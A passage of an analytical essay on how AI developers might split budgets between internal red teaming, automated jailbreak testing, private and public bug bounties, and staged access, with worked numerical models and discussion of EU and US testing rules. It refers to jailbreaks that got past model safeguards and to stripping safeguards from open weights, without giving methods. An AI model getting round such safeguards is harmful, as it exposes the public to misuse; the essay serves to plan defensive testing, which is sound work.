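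The result changes if the vendor can adjust its reward after the rules change. In the main example, such a vendor never gains from friction, because it can already reduce the number of researchers by paying less. Stenberg made much the same choice when he dropped the rewards instead of charging a fee.

But the model leaves out worthless reports, which are the reason for the rules. All its researchers are experts, and every report costs the same to process. It therefore omits the main benefit of friction, and a vendor shouldn't treat 0.21 as a threshold for its own program. The more useful result is a test that a vendor can apply to its own records. A rule has certainly helped if:

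savings on triage and rewards > cost of a breach × fall in valid severe reports

Suppose a rule saves $60,000 a year and the vendor receives two fewer valid severe reports. If a breach would cost $20,000, the rule has saved money overall, because attackers exploiting both unreported flaws would cost at most $40,000. If a breach would cost $1 million, the vendor can't tell from the test whether the rule saved money, because attackers might not have exploited either flaw.

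Oyama and colleagues point out that a filter that removes junk without deterring real researchers would be better than either more friction or none. The filter has to be accurate, though, because wrongly rejecting good reports also drives people away.

### OpenAI raises its rewards

OpenAI took a different approach in November 2026, when it began paying a 15% bonus for high-quality reports, such as those with a reliable demonstration. This encourages researchers to make their reports easier to check without penalising those who can't. According to Clubic, OpenAI didn't explicitly present the new rewards as a response to junk reports.

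The midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. A critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI had already raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

The bonuses account for the rest of the $172,000 maximum. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. OpenAI's total of $171,925 implies another 1.15 for the most loyal researchers:

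$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same multipliers turn $30,000 into about $51,577, OpenAI's example of the new reward for a flaw that allows account takeover with one click. This critical flaw would previously have earned $6,500, so its reward rose almost eightfold, while the reward for an exceptional flaw rose by 72%.

Pogorelec describes the bounty as complementing the Defense Factory. OpenAI announced the higher rewards alongside its internal sprint with Cathedral Systems, and it had previously asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to find and fix flaws, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. OpenAI is therefore spending more on both internal testing and outside bounties.

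That doesn't show that testing and bounties are complements in the economic sense. Suppose testing prevents half of a company's expected losses from attacks, a bounty prevents 40% of the rest, and each costs $30,000. If the expected loss is $50,000, neither is worth buying, since testing would save $25,000 and the bounty $20,000. If AI helps attackers and the expected loss rises to $200,000, the company should buy both. The bounty then saves $40,000 with testing, but it would save $80,000 without it, so the two are still substitutes.

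OpenAI had other reasons to pay more. Punto Informatico describes OpenAI's old rewards as rather low compared with those of competitors, and reports that researchers who found a way to read private chats received only $5,000.

### Cheap attacks on safeguards

Automated red teaming divides the costs of jailbreak testing in the same way, but checking is harder because an automated grader or a specialist has to judge the model's answers.

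Suppose a tool makes 100,000 attempts to get past a filter at two cents each, and 20 succeed. If the grader also wrongly flags 0.5% of the failures as successes, specialists have to read about 520 answers. The attempts cost $2,000, and reading the answers costs $26,000 at $50 each. If the 20 successes come from two distinct methods, the developer has paid $14,000 per method.

Halving the price of an attempt would save only $1,000. Reducing the grader's error rate to 0.05% would leave about 70 answers to read and cut the cost per method to about $2,750, so a developer planning to expand automated red teaming should probably spend on its grader first.

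The evidence on coverage is mixed. Anthropic's automated tests missed a universal jailbreak that the public found in 2025, but experts using automated tools later succeeded where bounty hunters had failed. The tools have become useful, but this success doesn't show how much they would have found without the experts.

A developer could measure this by running its tool alone on an old filter with known jailbreaks, provided the tool hadn't trained on them.

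### What should be left for outsiders

If the tool found eight of ten jailbreaks that had each earned $35,000, the developer could expect to save up to $280,000 on the next ten. It might keep the savings or offer much more for the two the tool can't find. Offering more makes sense if those two are dangerous and a larger reward would attract people able to find them. At Google, higher rewards affected the best reports much more than reports in general.

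When automated tools make internal search cheaper, a developer has good reason to stop paying outsiders for easy flaws, but not necessarily to cut the bounty's budget. Attackers can use the same tools, so finding those flaws before release is urgent. OpenAI's public safety bounty already excludes problems that are easy to find or widely known, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

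It would be better for the developer to run its own tools first and then pay for any serious flaw that isn't already in their results. Defining the remaining scope by listing types of flaw that automation misses would be risky, because a list based on curl's scan in May might have left out whatever the next scanner was about to find. Researchers would otherwise have to trust the developer not to claim falsely that it already knew about a flaw, so it could lodge a dated copy of its findings with the bounty platform.

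The fixed cost of triage may still determine whether a small developer should run a public bounty. If one employee at $150,000 a year handles 50 valid reports, triage adds $3,000 to the cost of each. If internal tools find 40 of those flaws first and the employee still has to read just as many invalid reports, triage adds $15,000 to the cost of each of the other ten. The developer might then do better with a small private bounty and an unpaid reporting channel for everyone else.

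## How the split depends on the kind of AI release

A jailbreak in a chatbot that the developer hosts can do harm until someone reports it and the developer repairs the filter. In a model that people have downloaded, the same jailbreak may keep working for years. A developer might therefore split the same budget between internal testing and bug bounties very differently for the two releases, even if testers and bounty hunters were equally good at finding flaws in both. The two releases differ in their exposure share, and a simple rule can show how much it matters.

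### A rule with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has $2 million to divide between internal testing, x, and a bounty after release, y, both in millions of dollars. The exposure share is e, so exponentials appear here as exp( ) to avoid confusion. The assumptions are:

- Internal testing leaves a fraction exp(−x) of the jailbreaks in the product at release.
- The bounty finds a fraction 1 − exp(−1.5y) of those.
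- A jailbreak that the bounty finds has already done a share e of its harm by the time the fix takes effect. One that nobody finds does all of its harm.

The harm that remains, as a fraction of the harm with no testing and no bounty, is then:

exp(−x) × [e + (1 − e) exp(−1.5y)]

None of these numbers comes from data. Using 1.5 means assuming that bounty hunters find more jailbreaks per dollar than staff do, at least at first.

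If the developer moves a small sum d from testing to a new bounty, the weaker testing raises the remaining harm by a proportion d, and the bounty lowers it by 1.5(1 − e)d. The bounty is therefore worth starting only if 1.5(1 − e) is more than 1, so e must be below one third.

Further bounty money achieves less because hunters have already found some of the jailbreaks. The best split is where the two effects are equal:

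1.5(1 − e) exp(−1.5y) = e + (1 − e) exp(−1.5y)

Solving for y gives:

y = (2/3) ln[(1 − e)/(2e)]

At e = 0.1, this is two-thirds of ln 4.5, or about $1 million, so the developer should split the money about equally between internal testing and bounties. At e = 0.5, the formula gives a negative number, so everything should go to internal testing. The best bounty budget is very sensitive to e, falling from $1.5 million at e = 0.05 to about $460,000 at e = 0.2 and to nothing from one third upwards. A developer probably can't estimate e accurately enough to choose between these amounts.

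The even split at e = 0.1 also depends on the budget. The formula for y doesn't include the total, so a developer with $4 million should still spend $1 million on the bounty and put the other $3 million into testing. More bounty money can't prevent the harm that happens before the fix.

### If staff can never find some jailbreaks

So far, staff could find any jailbreak if they searched for long enough. Suppose instead that 20% are permanently beyond them, because they lack the necessary skills or habits of thought. The fraction left after internal testing is then 0.2 + 0.8 exp(−x), and the condition for the best split becomes:

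0.8 exp(−x) / [0.2 + 0.8 exp(−x)] = 1.5(1 − e) exp(−1.5y) / [e + (1 − e) exp(−1.5y)]

At e = 0.5, with $1.5 million for testing and $0.5 million for the bounty, the left side is 0.47 and the right side is 0.48. The exact split is $1.49 million and $0.51 million. The table gives the remaining harm for five splits, with the lowest figure in each column in bold.

| Internal testing / bounty, $ million | e = 0.1, staff can find everything | e = 0.5, staff can find everything | e = 0.1, staff miss 20% | e = 0.5, staff miss 20% |
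|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.0 / 0 | 13.5% | **13.5%** | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| 1.5 / 0.5 | 11.7% | 16.4% | 19.9% | **27.9%** |
| 1.0 / 1.0 | **11.1%** | 22.5% | 14.9% | 30.2% |
| 0.5 / 1.5 | 11.8% | 33.5% | **13.4%** | 37.9% |
| 0 / 2.0 | 14.5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 52.5% |

The 20% blind spot raises the highest exposure share at which a bounty is worth starting, from 0.33 to about 0.77. But at an exposure share of 0.5, the bounty only lowers the remaining harm from 30.8% to 27.9%.

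A developer who can't tell which column applies might choose the split of $1.5 million and $0.5 million. It is at most 6.5 percentage points worse than the best split in any column, the smallest worst-case gap of the five. An even split can be 9 points worse, and spending everything on testing can be more than 17 points worse.

The rule treats all jailbreaks as equally harmful and e as fixed. But a larger bounty might also bring reports in sooner, which would lower e and make the bounty more valuable. The cost of checking reports reduces its value.

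### A hosted model whose jailbreaks do minor harm

The developer of the homework helper, for example, knows how long its repairs take and how long it keeps a model in service. If pupils misuse a jailbreak at a steady rate, the exposure share, e, is the number of days from release to the fix divided by the number of days the model is in use. With a fix on day 20 and 200 days of use, e is 0.1. With the same fix date, if the developer replaces the model after 60 days, removing its weaknesses, e is one third and the case for a bounty is much weaker.

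The developer would have to guess the share of jailbreaks its staff can never find and the value of the harm. At e = 0.1 and a 20% blind spot, the best split is about $0.5 million for testing and $1.5 million for the bounty. But the rule only shows how to divide a fixed sum, not whether the developer should spend it at all. If the jailbreaks would do only $500,000 of harm in total without testing or a bounty, the first dollar of rewards would prevent about 68 cents of harm (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5), and the first dollar of testing would prevent at most 50 cents. Both amounts are less than the dollar spent, so the developer should probably settle for some cheap automated tests and a free reporting channel.

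OpenAI's public safety bounty makes a similar distinction. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

A jailbreak that looks minor may turn out to be serious, though. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other open findings, or because the developer can't repair it soon. A slow repair also means a high exposure share, so jailbreaks raised for the second reason would be the ones a bounty after release helps with least.

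### A hosted model that could help with an attack

The developer of a model that could help with biological or cyber attacks still knows how quickly it can act on a report. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 after Amazon researchers jailbroke it, the company kept any attackers from using the jailbreak while it fixed the problem, but lost nearly three weeks of sales.

Anthropic has since said it will begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe kind of jailbreak as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Both should reduce harm after a report arrives, but they don't help during the weeks or months when an attacker has a jailbreak that nobody has reported.

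Developers can only guess how much harm happens before the fix, and the amount probably differs between cyber and biology. Repairing the filter cuts off a criminal who needs the model's help at every stage of a cyberattack, but it doesn't take back usable instructions for a biological weapon that someone has already obtained. For a single disaster, e is the chance that it happens before the fix, given that it would happen at some point without the fix. Developers have no record of such disasters to use in estimating e.

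With the 20% blind spot, an exposure share of 0.5 would justify spending $500,000 on a bounty, while 0.8 would justify none. A developer might reasonably choose 0.5 for cyber and 0.8 for biology. It would then rely on internal testing and private programs before release for biology, and run a bounty after release mainly for cyber.

The share of serious bypasses that testers miss before release is also a guess. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. The Amazon researchers later found a bypass that Anthropic considers minor, but it can't show whether testers miss 2% or 40% of the serious ones.

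### An open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so e is close to 1. Suppose e is 0.95, 20% of the jailbreaks are impossible for staff to find, and the developer is already spending $2 million on testing. The last dollar of testing still reduces the remaining harm nearly five times as much as the first dollar of a bounty would, so the developer should spend its whole budget on work before release.

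Even this overstates what internal testing can achieve. The rule assumes that a developer can repair any jailbreak its testers find, but an attacker who can remove the safeguards may not need a jailbreak. Any estimate of how many attackers would do this is a guess, but if most of them would, even perfect jailbreak testing would prevent little harm.

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, the more useful test is what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, because the developer can still withhold the weights if the results show that it should. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that letting evaluators retrain a model is especially valuable when users will be able to modify it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Seger and others recommended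 against unrestricted release of the most capable models and proposed staged release and gated access to keep many of the benefits of openness.

A developer could also host the model for a few months, run a bounty on it and fix what hunters find before publishing the weights. The bounty would be worth paying for only if it covered weaknesses in the model itself, since a filter on the developer's servers won't protect downloaded copies.

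### Why some harm calls for more testing first

The case for spending more before release is strongest where a mistake is permanent. A developer can still release a model after waiting another month, but it can't undo an attack that results from releasing too early. It can recognize this difference without a precise estimate of e.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for advanced AI models, reproduced as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists features that can contribute to a "systemic risk", which roughly means a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Two of these features are that harm can happen faster than anyone can respond and that it may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

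*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could eventually decide whether to authorize the release of a high-risk model based on independent tests. If the results weren't good enough, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Anthropic's 2026 commitments are weaker but have a similar aim. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic has promised to give the US government early access to the model and its safeguards, and to provide technical staff to help the evaluators.

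More testing by the same staff eventually stops helping. If staff can never find 20% of the jailbreaks, doubling the internal budget from $2 million to $4 million reduces the share left at release from 31% to 21%, and no further increase can get it below 20%. To find the rest, the developer needs different testers, either before or after release.

### The case for outsiders

Longpre and others made the case for outside reviewers in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Charnock and colleagues cite their work for the claims that these reviewers bring different expertise and methods, have no clear conflict of interest, and can expose blind spots in a company's own evaluations.

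Differences in expertise could shrink the 20% that staff never find. The rule doesn't account for the conflict of interest, because it assumes that a developer acts on everything it learns. A company close to a launch date may prefer to treat a worrying result as a false alarm, and an independent evaluator has less reason to. A bounty provides this check only if the hunters can tell someone outside the company what they found, which the strict secrecy agreements in the biological programs largely prevent.

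None of these arguments requires the developer to wait until after release. But continuing to pay afterwards lets bounty hunters attack the version that people actually use, for as long as the program lasts. Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. They usually don't have time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. During a longer test before release, the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the evaluators saw.

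A developer that accepts it can't remove every jailbreak also needs a way to learn about the rest. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and reported at the end of June that expert researchers were still red-teaming Fable 5. It says that it and its safety partners aim to find major jailbreaks before malicious actors do. That is a good reason to keep searching after release, but it doesn't determine how much of the search should be done through a bounty.

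### Bringing outsiders in before the public

A private bounty before release avoids exposing the public, but each dollar may find less because fewer people take part for less time. Suppose a developer has $500,000 for either a private bounty before release or a public one afterwards, with the same invented rate of discovery for the public bounty as before. The private bounty only has to be this effective per dollar to prevent as much harm:

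| Exposure share | Effectiveness the private bounty needs, relative to the public one |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 7% |

At e = 0.5, for example, the public bounty would leave 73.6% of the harm it could have prevented. A private bounty matches that with a discovery rate of 0.61 instead of 1.5, since exp(−0.61 × 0.5) is also about 0.736. The smaller private group therefore has to be nearly as productive as the public one to be the better choice for a minor chatbot, but it can be much less productive for an open-weight model.

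Deeper access can make a small group more productive. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With "black-box" access, testers see only what the model produces. "Grey-box" access might include retraining the model or seeing how its safety filters respond. "White-box" access lets testers examine everything inside the model and inspect the filters directly. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks.

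Besides paying bounty rewards, a developer that gives outside testers greater access needs staff to set up and supervise that access. It also risks a leak that could show attackers how to get past the filters. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems, for example by using time-limited accounts, recording what testers do and having one staff member coordinate the work. They recommend the deepest access when a model is a large step beyond earlier ones or when the decision to release it depends on the results. A minor update probably doesn't require it.

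Staged access takes longer but lets more people use the model before the public does. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic expanded access to its Mythos model from roughly 50 organizations to 200 in June 2026. Later that month, Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5 to a group of government-approved US organizations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

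If staging prevented 90% of the harm that would otherwise occur before a fix, it could cut the exposure share from 0.5 to about 0.05. This assumes that the developer finishes its repairs before the full release and that staging delays that release without shortening it. If staff could find every jailbreak given enough time, this reduction would raise the best reward budget from nothing to about $1.5 million. Staging and rewards for outsiders could therefore make each other more valuable, although each month of staging delays sales.

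But early access helps only if people attack the safeguards that the public will later rely on. An organization could use the less guarded Mythos 5 for months without learning anything about Fable 5's filters. If researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's early-access partners, had been able to attack Fable 5 for a few weeks before launch, they might have found their bypass in time for Anthropic to fix it quietly.

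### Rules on minimum testing

The EU Code comes closest to setting a minimum. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to their internal evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's copy gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Under the same text, evaluators should also test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and retraining meant to remove them. The retraining test is especially relevant to open-weight models.

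A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty.

The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, and the people who led its drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies. The homework helper's developer would almost certainly not be one of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

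Twenty business days of work by five evaluators who each cost $150,000 a year would cost only about $58,000, or 3% of a $2 million budget. Delaying a release by a month could cost far more, which may help explain why companies have often allowed less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Thorough outside evaluations before release also make a later bounty less valuable. If they cut the share of jailbreaks that nobody can find before release from 20% to 10%, for example, the best bounty at e = 0.5 would fall from about $500,000 to $250,000.

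The United States has set a maximum length for government testing but no minimum. Under the executive order of June 2, 2026, the government asks developers to voluntarily give it up to 30 days of access to their most powerful models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. According to Mondaq, the government gets this access before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners and may help choose those partners, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

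The administration finalized the voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the government plans to test safeguards, or how much of a developer's own testing and private bounties government testing could replace.
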